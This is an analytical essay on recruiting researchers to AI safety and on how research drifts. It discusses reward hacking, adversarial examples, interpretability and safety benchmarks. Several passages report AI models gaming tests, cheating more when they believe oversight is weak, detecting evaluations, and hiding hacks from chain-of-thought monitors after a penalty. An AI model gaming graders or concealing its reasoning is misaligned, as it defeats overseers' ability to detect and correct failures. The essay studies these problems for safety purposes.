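Critch's scores and the x-risk sheet predate ChatGPT, so they are based on guesses about how research on image classifiers and game-playing agents would apply to systems that didn't exist yet. Researchers can now test some of these guesses, and have done so most thoroughly for reward hacking.

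### Reward hacking as a test case

The everyday mechanism is simple selection. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of coding tasks. It cheats in 10 of them, for example by writing code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. Nine of those attempts pass, compared with 45 of the 90 honest ones. If training makes the model more like its 54 successful attempts, 9 of which cheated, its rate of cheating rises from 10% to about 17%. With the same pass rates it would reach 26% after a second round and 39% after a third. Nobody wanted a cheating model, but cheating earned the reward more often. (The figures are invented, and real training is less tidy.)

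A catastrophe would require more than a model that has learned to fool a test script. Such a model might have picked up a narrow trick, or it might have become willing to deceive people in general. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study on this question, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. As the title indicates, it links cheating in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products to broader misalignment.

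A later paper, *Why do models task game?* (2026), tested whether models cheat out of crude habit or in an honest attempt to do what the user wanted. For one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, cheating was more than a habit. Changing the model's beliefs about whether anyone was overseeing it, how capable the grader was, or whether partial success earned points changed whether it cheated.

This is useful evidence for the recruiter because a tendency that depends on beliefs about oversight is much closer to the fear of catastrophe than a fixed bad habit is. A fixed habit would show up in any good test, but a model that adjusts to the grader's ability may behave well in the very tests meant to catch it. This doesn't mean the model has a long-term plan, just as a student who copies homework only when the teacher is careless needn't have one.

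Researchers can also test directly whether minor cheating leads to serious harm. *Appendices: supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking* trained models on examples of fairly harmless cheating and included a scenario with much higher stakes, in which a system conducting a drone survey could improve its reward through arson. In one printed response, the model refuses, calls the idea an extreme breach of professional conduct, and recommends reporting the findings accurately. A single refusal can't show how often models refuse, but the design suits a sceptical recruit because it replaces a vague worry about where cheating leads with a rate that anyone can measure.

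A more general approach is to measure what training selects for. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for describing the training pressures that make some traits more common. Arguments about those pressures have so far been mostly qualitative. If the framework can separate the pressure that produces ordinary cheating from that which produces deception of supervisors, it will help show whether the two behaviors share a mechanism.

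### When the remedy hides the failure

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can read it. If a model writes that it will print the expected output instead of solving the problem, an obvious remedy is to penalise that sentence. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a similar case, a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

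Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that the model used words related to hacking 61% less often over the course of training. But features of its solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end.

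If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the ones the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have thought the penalty was working well.

Google compared this with a similar run in which it had hidden the model's thoughts. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The direction of the effect is expected from selection, because when training penalizes cheating that the model mentions, attempts that cheat without mentioning it earn the most reward.

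The problem passed the shared-mechanism test, but the remedy failed the concealment test and made concealment more common. This is a poor result even for someone who only wanted working code, because the shortcuts continued and became harder to find. It is considerably worse for someone worried about catastrophe, because written reasoning is one of the few places where a supervisor might see a dangerous plan before the system acts on it. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

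Google noticed the rise in hacking because it examined the model's solutions as well as its words. This check can work even when the model's words don't reveal a hack, but it requires knowing what a hack looks like, and a more capable model may produce new kinds.

Developers may also underestimate how well a model can hide things. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling what its written reasoning showed, better than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

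*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This benefits users directly, but whether it also helps prevent catastrophe depends on why the models cheat less. If they have stopped looking for shortcuts, they would be safer in other settings too, but they might not be if they avoid only the shortcuts their developers know how to detect.

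### Three problems compared

A recruiter could offer a sceptic work on reward hacking, robustness to small changes in images, or calibrated confidence. All three have practical uses, and machine-learning researchers know how to work on them, but they differ quite a lot on the tests of relevance to catastrophe.

| Problem | Same mechanism? | Does the remedy work on a more capable system? | Does it work if the system conceals the failure? |
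|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Probably | Only if the checks improve too | Checking the work can; penalising written reasoning doesn't |
| Small changes to images | Partly | Doubtful | Only indirectly, by protecting monitors |
| Calibrated confidence | Weakly | Only where people can learn the answers | No |

Of the concrete problems, reward hacking has the strongest case for bearing on catastrophe. Training that rewards a measured result can lead a model to fake safety reports as well as test reports, and there is now some direct evidence about the conditions in which models cheat. A developer who fixes each loophole after finding it will fall behind a system that finds loopholes faster. Tests that the model never sees during training are harder to game. Because remedies vary so much, a recruiter should ask applicants how they would know if their method had only taught the model to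 hide its cheating better.

Research on small image changes that fool a classifier is relevant because searching for such changes resembles searching for plans that fool a scorer. But a system searching for a high score has no reason to stay within a fixed distance of an ordinary plan, so a defence that works only within that distance may give no protection. The test of concealment hardly applies to the image model, because it is the one being deceived. The test does apply when a deceptive system is trying to fool a monitor, and a robust monitor would help there.

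Calibration is very useful, but it has the weakest link to catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare a model's stated confidence to the dials in a chemical plant. If the dials are unreliable, the operators learn to ignore them and one day ignore a real warning. Poor calibration could contribute to a disaster on any scale, but it would rarely be the main cause. Researchers can also measure calibration only where they eventually learn the truth, and more capable systems will answer more questions that nobody can check.

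Concealment is a more basic problem, because a calibration score, like an error rate, ignores which claims are wrong. A system that makes 1,000 claims with 99% confidence and gets 10 wrong is perfectly calibrated, even if those 10 were deliberate lies on the questions that mattered most. Many calibration methods also adjust only the confidence a finished model reports, which avoids adding to capabilities but doesn't change the model's goals.

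Hendrycks and his co-author advised safety researchers against using the popular Brier score as their main measure of calibration, since researchers could improve it just by building a more capable model. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. A model that says 70% and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21, while one that says 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is more accurate.

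A recruiter can sometimes make a problem more relevant to catastrophe without making it less attractive to scientists. Someone who studies altered images could attack and defend the models that score other systems' work, with no limit on how much the input can be changed. A calibration researcher could look for cases where a model's stated confidence doesn't match evidence from its internal computations. Both projects would still produce measurable results and publishable papers, and even companies unconcerned about catastrophe would want the answers.

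## Why might research drift away from catastrophe?

A recruiter can choose a problem carefully but can't control how research on it develops. Five years later, the recruits may have students, favourite methods and a dataset that forty other groups use, and all of them may be working on something that would make little difference in a catastrophe. Seth Baum worried in 2016 that researchers would crowd into topics that were merely popular. A field can drift towards problems of low relevance in at least four ways.

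### Four ways to drift

Selection can shift a field's focus even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose 100 researchers start on a hard problem that is highly relevant to catastrophe, and another 100 start on an easy problem that is not. Each year, 30% of the first group give up for lack of results, compared with 10% of the second. After five years, 17 people are left on the hard problem and 59 on the easy one, so the share of the field working on the hard problem has fallen from half to 22%. These numbers are invented, but funders could cause a similar shift by renewing the grants of people who have results.

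Researchers can also start to optimize a measure instead of the goal it stands for, as the cleaning robot did in the earlier example of Goodhart's law. A paper that improves the usual score can get published even if it doesn't serve the original purpose. Students who join later learn the score from earlier papers and may never think much about why anyone chose it.

Relabelling is different because people continue the same research and change only its description. A call for alignment proposals gives them a reason to do so. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists grant applications among the causes of research that claims to improve safety but mostly advances capabilities. It also lists reputation, saying that work by famous safety researchers often counts as safety work by default, even if it would look like an ordinary capabilities paper under other names. Relabelling wastes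 the funder's money at first, and it can change the field later if the funder chooses reviewers from among the people who relabelled their work.

Commercial uses attract researchers too, and companies can discourage work that doesn't suit them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. This influenced which projects people were willing to start, since people don't want to spend months on a paper that the company may not release. This is one anonymous account of one company, and it doesn't show which subjects people avoided. But the commercial pull is a particular concern when recruiting sceptics, because much of what makes a problem worth solving if the probability of catastrophe is zero is its commercial value.

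Sceptics have less reason than worried researchers to resist any of these pressures. But worried researchers may not resist them either, and one of the best-known arguments about drift is mostly about people who fear catastrophe.

### Wentworth's argument

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post that compares his colleagues to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there.

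Wentworth starts from the premise that the large majority of people in AI safety work on easy problems rather than on plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. He links to earlier arguments for this premise instead of defending it in the post, which he says is not meant to convince people who disagree. He wants to explain how the field got into this state.

His next premise is that people can see whether research is making progress much more easily than whether it matters. He imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who enter the field through a programme such as MATS or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when its supervisors can't see the truth themselves. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the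 same months on debate. He produces a few small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and continues. His funders can see that he has produced something, but it is very hard to measure whether he has made humanity any safer.

Wentworth then assumes that researchers and funders act on what they can see. If they do, people like Bob stay and people like Alice leave, until most of the field works on easy problems regardless of their value. He acknowledges that this model doesn't show the easy problems are the wrong ones, a conclusion that depends on his first premise.

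He thinks AI companies select theories in much the same way. Suppose a chief executive who wants to win the race to human-level AI also needs a safety strategy, and consults two well-known thinkers. Eliezer believes alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul's views might permit racing if stretched somewhat. The executive adopts Paul's views as company policy, and the version that spreads through the company is even more favorable to racing than Paul's actual views.

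According to Wentworth, newcomers often turn away from hard problems before a funder can influence them, so selection is only part of the explanation. His example is Carol, who is also studying how to elicit latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors its supervisors rely on. For instance, an AI system guarding a warehouse could put a photograph of full shelves in front of the camera. Training it on the camera's pictures would then reward it even though the warehouse was empty. Carol briefly wonders whether any method could work without accurate sensors, but she sees nowhere to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier.

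In Wentworth's account, any reasons Carol gives come after she has chosen the easier problem. She may say that it is a useful step, or that solving it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Most often she doesn't think about it at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful. Wentworth doesn't expect argument to help much, since someone who loses one justification will find another. This makes the theory difficult to test. Some people in Carol's position have good reasons for choosing the easier problem, and the theory gives no way to tell them from people who flinched from the harder one.

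Wentworth blames the drift on recruitment. He says most recent newcomers came through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The clubs attract fairly typical science students, but he thinks finding a way into the hard problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. He doesn't insist on a PhD, and has only an undergraduate degree himself, but when he tried training people, he found no substitute for years of technical study. At ILIAD, a theory conference, he met people who did see ways to attack the hard problems. He would recruit more people like them into a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that their colleagues would reward progress on those problems.

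Unlike the Alignment Project, Wentworth wants recruits to face the central problem directly and to keep their distance from most people already working on alignment.

### Replies to Wentworth

One reply is that researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. A later review of Wentworth's post calls much of what he criticises "correct prioritization by tractability". Suppose a problem's value depends only on how much solving it would help prevent catastrophe. A hard problem is worth 1,000 units, and a year's work has a one in 1,000 chance of solving it. An easier problem is worth 10, with a 30% chance of success. The expected values are 1 and 3, so the easier problem is the better choice. But if solving the easier problem would do nothing to prevent catastrophe, it is worth zero, however good the chances. The reply therefore works only if solving the easier problem would help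 at least a little, and Wentworth's first premise is that it would not.

People who share his fear of catastrophe disagree about that premise. One commenter estimated that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the larger problem. Another had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority had chosen comfortable problems. They know different people, so both impressions could be accurate. Bob's subject is also a poor example of an easy problem, since theorists have spent years trying to stop dishonest debaters from hiding flaws in long arguments.

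A milder version of the complaint is that mainstream alignment research may be useful, but so many people now do it that one more theorist could add more by working on neglected foundational questions. This version doesn't need the disputed premise, and it seems right. It is a reason to fund more foundational work, but it doesn't show that the rest of the field has gone wrong.

Leo Gao, another commenter, pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. Alignment may be quite normal in this respect. That is only partly reassuring, because other fields have better ways to find out which work was good. Medicine can tolerate a lot of poor research because clinical trials eventually show which drugs help patients, but nobody can run a trial to find out which alignment method prevents a catastrophe.

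The reviewer who defended tractability also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars, and called his plan to recruit smarter people uninteresting. One person who had recruited mathematics olympiad medallists and students from one of France's most selective universities reported that the people who succeeded in the field were those who already cared about the risk and shared their work online, rather than the most brilliant. The same person dismissed Scott Aaronson's work at OpenAI as research on what is easy to study rather than what matters. The medallists and students were younger than Wentworth's postdocs, so this isn't a fair test of his proposal, but it suggests that able people won't stay in the field without some motive.

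Whatever its weaknesses, Wentworth's argument is mostly about people who already believe in catastrophic risk. Students who join through effective altruism clubs have usually heard the case for that risk and taken it seriously. If he is right that they drift anyway, requiring recruits to fear catastrophe would not prevent drift. Belief might even have made things worse in Alice's case, since she leaves the hard problem because she wants to make a difference and can see that she isn't. A mathematician who worked on the problem because she found it beautiful might have stayed for another ten years.

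### Adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples, the altered inputs that fool a model, is a good test of whether a precise, measurable problem keeps a field focused on its original goal. In one demonstration, a model correctly recognises a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the picture, the model is 99% confident that it shows guacamole. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, told alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that the example mattered because it pointed to a weakness in all machine-learning models, not because of the cat itself.

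Researchers turned this into a game with exact rules. The attacker starts with an image x, whose correct label is y, and looks for a change δ that makes the model's error, L(x + δ, y), as large as possible while keeping the size of δ within a limit ε. A common limit is 8/255, which means that each colour value in a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. The attacker can find δ with the same procedure that trains the model, by adjusting the image instead of the model's internal numbers. A defence's score is the share of images the model still classifies correctly under attack.

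Adversarial examples are a concrete problem of the kind recruiters look for, and they attracted a great deal of work. Carlini's (2018) reading guide, last updated in November 2019, linked to a list of more than 1,000 papers on them. Waseda University's *New pages* reports that the list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025.

By 2018 some leading researchers thought that much of the work on defences against adversarial examples had lost its purpose. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no convincing example of a real attacker who would have to keep changes imperceptible. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over. Yet researchers had used essentially this restriction in more than fifty recent papers, and in many they justified the work on security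 grounds.

Many of the defences also made models worse at recognising unaltered images. An attacker who kept submitting unaltered images until the model got one wrong would therefore have found the defended model easier to fool.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to create the game. Gilmer and colleagues explain that he and his collaborators meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. But the best solutions more or less optimised the score directly and did not seem to carry over. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence for a standard set of handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken under the usual rules. When they changed only the unimportant pixels in the background, the defence failed every time. Drawing a random line across a digit also caused errors, half the time within six attempts.

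Even the reported scores were often wrong. By 2018 Carlini and his collaborators had shown that 18 defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts over 50 published defences that later attacks defeated. In his talk, Carlini demonstrated how easy it could be to defeat one. A defence from a leading security conference had an accuracy of 92% on normal images, and its inventors' own attack appeared to raise that to 100%. An attack should not make a model more accurate, so Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

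The field made some progress. The best reliable scores on a standard set of small images improved steadily until about 2020, then levelled off. Researchers also learned how to test a defence properly. Carlini says he can find out within two days whether a defence for an image model works, though he doesn't think anybody can do this for a language model. But he describes the overall result of more than nine thousand papers as very limited progress on one small problem.

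He warned alignment researchers that their problem is harder. He and three colleagues expanded on this in *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), cautioning that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. The cat game had a clear definition of success, but researchers trying to stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers often ask another language model to judge what counts as harmful. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can then score almost perfectly, even if it makes the same mistakes. Rando and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding go back to small, formal problems. They also present the opposing view, that the subject has become harder because researchers are finally dealing with real attackers.

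Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that a toy problem had displaced the real one is compatible with Rando and colleagues' call for more toy problems. A toy problem is useful as long as people check whether its solutions work elsewhere and move on if they don't. By 2018, the solutions to the problem Gilmer and colleagues criticized had done badly on that check, yet well over 12,000 papers followed. The list of papers is unfiltered, and many of them will have studied other kinds of attack, so the total doesn't measure wasted work. But the subject kept growing despite published criticism from prominent researchers, including one who had helped to set the rules.

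Disbelief in the goal can't explain this drift, because the stated goal was security and nobody doubts that attackers exist. Researchers replaced the goal with the measure because scores made papers easy to write and compare, and because the work had begun as curiosity about neural networks, with the concern about security added later. The subject may well be relevant to catastrophe. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that most plans for alignment depend on helper models, which would need to withstand attack. A field can therefore drift while its subject remains important, if researchers work on a version of the problem that is no longer connected to the reason for studying it.

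### Interpretability

Interpretability is the largest category of safety papers, and researchers disagree about which interpretability work counts as drift. Much of its recent growth has been in mechanistic interpretability, which in its ambitious form tries to work out the algorithms inside a model.

The word "mechanistic" has become rather vague. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses. The strictest requires a claim about what causes a model's behaviour. A looser technical use covers any study of a model's internals. People also use the word for a particular community of researchers and for the entire field of interpretability.

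Researchers in language processing were studying the insides of models before the mechanistic community took up language models. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), many of them accused the newcomers of "rediscovering" existing methods, while the newcomers argued that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight. The older community has since adopted the newcomers' label, partly for the reasons in Saphra and Wiegreffe's joke about advisors, grants and free pizza. Relations have evidently improved, since Saphra co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, with researchers from Anthropic and LawZero.

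This is a fairly clear case of relabelling, and the people who relabelled their work often didn't share the newcomers' fears about AI. But it isn't clearly drift, because a study of how a model stores grammar is no less relevant to catastrophe after its author starts calling it mechanistic. If the relabelling harms anyone, it harms funders who count such studies as evidence that the field is growing.

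Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks called the surge of interest in interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Hendrycks had reservations about a broad push for the subject in 2021, so he isn't a neutral judge. But if he is right, people who fear catastrophe led the field into a subject that does little to prevent it.

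In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of human-level AI, and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are stand-ins that researchers can test on current models. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had already told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer expected to reverse-engineer models fully, but that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be useful alongside other safeguards.

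*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses an example from Anthropic, in which a Claude Sonnet model could sometimes detect that it was being tested. This makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Researchers can respond by steering the model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. This simple technique worked better than more complex methods. If steering is enough, safety is a weaker reason to spend years mapping every part of the model.

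The team says ambitious interpretability had been too far from the problems that matter, and that the new plan brings it closer. Some critics think the drift begins with the new plan. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability takes a lot of resources, and that under the new plan it has to compete on scores with methods that need fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, so the work that survives will be whatever scores best, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A comment on the team's announcement objects more broadly that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful; Newton, for example, could not have predicted what people would do with mechanics.

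The objection about Newton is weaker than it sounds, because people remember the curious scientists whose work turned out to matter and forget the others. The worry about scores is more serious, because a proxy task can lose its connection to catastrophe, as the cat game in adversarial examples research lost its connection to security. The team would need to keep checking that methods that do well on the proxy also help with the real problem, and to drop the proxy if they don't.

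Belief seems to have played a part in this case. The team gave up a research programme after years of work, while many others still found it exciting, because the team wanted to help make advanced AI safe and thought the programme wasn't doing enough. A team that studied neural networks out of curiosity would not have had that reason to stop. This suggests that belief can help a group correct its course, even if belief also helped set the original course.

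### Safety benchmarks

Ren and colleagues asked whether scores on safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable, which is easier to measure than relevance. If so, a company could train a larger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these results into a single score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score accounted for about 71% of that variation, and they used it as a measure of general capabilities. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% that one is the exact reverse of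 the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, for research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
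| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The top four benchmarks in the table therefore correlate with general capabilities at least as strongly as a typical capabilities test does. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are entangled with capabilities in this way.

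A recruiter achieves little by paying a scientist to raise the scores at the top of the table, because companies will probably raise them anyway by building better models. The problems at the bottom tend to get worse as models improve. However, the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations can change. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older tests of robustness measured something distinct in earlier models but no longer do. If so, research can drift even while researchers keep working on the same task.

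A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a problem relevant to catastrophe. Resistance to small changes in images had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary accuracy, so it counts as distinct from capabilities, yet it is the research problem that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. The method can detect drift towards capabilities, but not drift towards useless puzzles. It also compares different models, whereas a researcher may hold the model fixed and test whether a new technique makes it safer. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon such controls. For example, early work on how well image models handle corrupted pictures adjusted for each model's general ability, but later work moved away from this.

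Ren and colleagues also describe BBQ, a test of social bias that includes some questions with a clear correct answer as a contrast to the ambiguous ones. Results on the clear questions have a 76.8% correlation with capabilities. The BBQ paper didn't present these results as a test of bias, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues blame public relations for some cases of this kind and grant applications for others, but they present no data on anyone's motives.

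Of Ren and colleagues' results, those on scalable oversight are the hardest to reconcile with the view that belief in catastrophic risk prevents drift. They say this research became popular among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, while most other AI researchers showed little interest. The two scalable oversight datasets they examined were among the closest to pure capabilities tests, and they argue that many of the methods amount to getting better answers to difficult questions.

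That criticism is partly unfair. GPQA, one of the two datasets, was meant to provide questions hard enough for realistic experiments on supervising systems that know more than people do. An experiment on debate should measure how much the debate helps a judge who couldn't have answered alone, and a model's raw score on GPQA doesn't measure that. But a raw score is much easier to obtain than an experiment with human judges, and deadlines can push researchers toward it even if they fear catastrophe.

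## When is a larger but less focused field worth having?

A field that has drifted can still be worth having. If it is large enough, the small part of its work that bears on catastrophe may exceed everything a smaller, more committed group could produce. A simple model shows what the comparison depends on:

net relevant work = N × (r − c)

N is the number of recruits, and r is the share of their work that is relevant. For each recruit, experienced researchers give up an amount c of their own relevant work to mentor the recruit and review the results.

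Suppose that a call for applications requiring belief in catastrophic risk brings in 20 people with r = 0.7, while an open call brings in 200 with r = 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) If newcomers take up none of experienced researchers' time, the open call yields 20 researcher-years and the restricted call yields 14. If each newcomer takes up 0.05 of an experienced researcher's year, or about two and a half weeks, the open call yields a net 10 and the restricted call a net 13. The open call would then need r = 0.115 to match the restricted one.

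The gap between 0.1 and 0.115 is only three researcher-years of relevant work among 200 people. A funder who examined 100 of the projects at random would typically misjudge r by about three percentage points, even if the reviewers recognised relevant work perfectly. Funders therefore can't expect to settle the question by estimating r.

If the 20 believers would have answered the open call anyway, they account for 14 of its 20 units. The other 180 people add 6 units but take up 9 in mentoring and review, so the loss comes from them. They are worth having as a group only if each takes up less than about eight working days of an experienced researcher's time. But some of the 180 will do a lot of relevant work and most will do none, so the funder would do better to choose among them than to exclude them all.

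### What the model leaves out

A few researchers produce most of the important results. Suppose one recruit in 100 is exceptional. A group of 200 then has an 87% chance of including at least one, compared with 18% for a group of 20. But an exceptional researcher who works on an irrelevant problem doesn't help. If a tenth of the larger group and seven tenths of the smaller group work on relevant problems, the chance that at least one exceptional person is among them is 18% for the larger group and 13% for the smaller. That is close to the ratio of people working on relevant problems, 20 to 14, so uneven talent by itself hardly changes the comparison. Uneven talent does favour the larger group if advisers can spot the one or two exceptional people and interest them in a relevant problem, which takes much less time than guiding all 200.

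Safety research can also speed up capabilities, which counts against the open call. Its recruits do 180 researcher-years of irrelevant work, compared with 6 for the believers. If each irrelevant year did 6% as much harm as a relevant year does good, the open call's net gain of 10 would disappear. But the harm depends on what the recruits would have done otherwise. A machine-learning researcher who would have made chatbots more capable may do less harm after joining, even when working on a useless safety problem. If an economist would have studied auctions instead, any harm from their safety work is additional.

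A larger field has more legitimacy and more influence over technical standards, which favours the open call. If each recruit added 0.02 units of value in this way, whatever they worked on, the open call would win by 14 to 13.4. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a reason to build up a field before it is needed. In a crisis, governments have to act quickly and tend to use ideas that researchers have already developed. They suggest that methods for spotting anomalies might by then be simple and reliable enough to write into regulations.

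Legitimacy may depend more on who joins than on how many do. Transformer credits a handful of established academics, including Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, with bringing alignment to the attention of mainstream machine-learning researchers. The Center for AI Safety (2023), a non-profit, invited just a dozen philosophers to a seven-month fellowship. They wrote 21 papers, started three workshops at leading philosophy conferences and arranged a special issue of a top journal, which received more than 30 submissions. A large field can also use its influence badly. A standards committee full of people who study small changes to images might require companies' models to withstand those changes, because its members know how to measure that.

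Newcomers also change what a field rewards. In *The Median Researcher Problem*, John Wentworth argues that ordinary researchers, rather than the best ones, mostly determine which ideas spread. If most people in a field understand statistics poorly, bad studies can become popular even though the best researchers see their flaws. Suppose that 50 people already work on alignment with r = 0.7. Adding the 200 open-call recruits lowers the average to 0.22. If the newcomers' tastes then influenced reviewers and hiring committees enough to lower the original 50 researchers' r to 0.5, the field would lose 10 units, as much as the open call had gained.

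Several readers of Wentworth's post thought he had overstated the influence of ordinary researchers. One suggested that about a fifth of researchers have most of the influence. Another pointed to lab heads, who can discourage bad methods in their own groups. A third said that median engineers copy the best ones because everyone can see whose machines work. Alignment has no such test, so that last point helps little there. But if lab heads matter most, a funder should worry more about who supervises 200 recruits than about what the recruits believe.

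A field's size may cause problems even when everyone in it is competent. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They counted a paper as disruptive, roughly, if later papers cited it without also citing the work it built on. They estimated that 49% of papers are disruptive in a field that publishes 1,000 a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on work they already know, and that new ideas arriving too quickly crowd each other out. The effect of size remained after they accounted for a field's age, but they could not rule out other explanations.

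Alignment is still near the small end of that range, with about 1,000 safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences in 2026. If the pattern holds, a new idea can still redirect the field fairly easily, but problems that become standard as it grows may be hard to displace later. The choice of problems to offer the first large wave of recruits is therefore especially important.

Some recruits may become more concerned about catastrophe as they learn more, which would favour the open call. The two calls would tie if just five of the 200 went from doing 10% relevant work to 70%. That seems achievable, but the best evidence about career changes comes from people who already share the concern. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a 2026 post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports a survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When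 asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme that the grantmaker's team was funding. A quarter named university groups, and a fifth named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

These programmes evidently matter to people who end up in the field, but the survey doesn't cover those who attended a few meetings and lost interest. Many of the programmes also discuss the danger openly. In the same post, Buck Shlegeris praises efforts to get people, especially those who care about the scale of a problem, to think through the issues around powerful AI. This supports recruiting more people, but mainly those with a high r. The grantmaker's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and the post acknowledges that such work can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, putting off potential sympathisers or giving influence to the wrong people.

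Believers have an advantage if they can start sooner. Suppose they begin useful work immediately, while open-call recruits need two years to learn the subject. Even ignoring the mentoring those recruits need, the open call produces more work only if more than six years and eight months remain before powerful AI arrives. With five years left, it produces 60 units to the believers' 70. For someone who expects powerful AI within three years, recruiting sceptics therefore makes sense only if they can be useful almost at once.

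Several of these factors strengthen the case for recruiting established researchers, who need help with AI but not with how to do research. They can start on a well-chosen question within months, whereas 200 undergraduates might finish their training too late.

### The Center for AI Safety's estimates

The Center for AI Safety commissioned a more detailed model of field-building in 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* apply the model to actual programmes and measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a problem as relevant as adversarial robustness.

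The model then applies weights. A professor counts as 10 scientists, while an engineer or a doctoral student counts as a tenth of one. Work on trojans (hidden backdoors) counts 10 times as much as work on adversarial robustness, and work on stopping models from seeking power counts 100 times as much. Work that the Center considers to have limited relevance gets a weight of zero. Research also loses 20% of its value for every year it is delayed, and the model accounts for people who leave AI.

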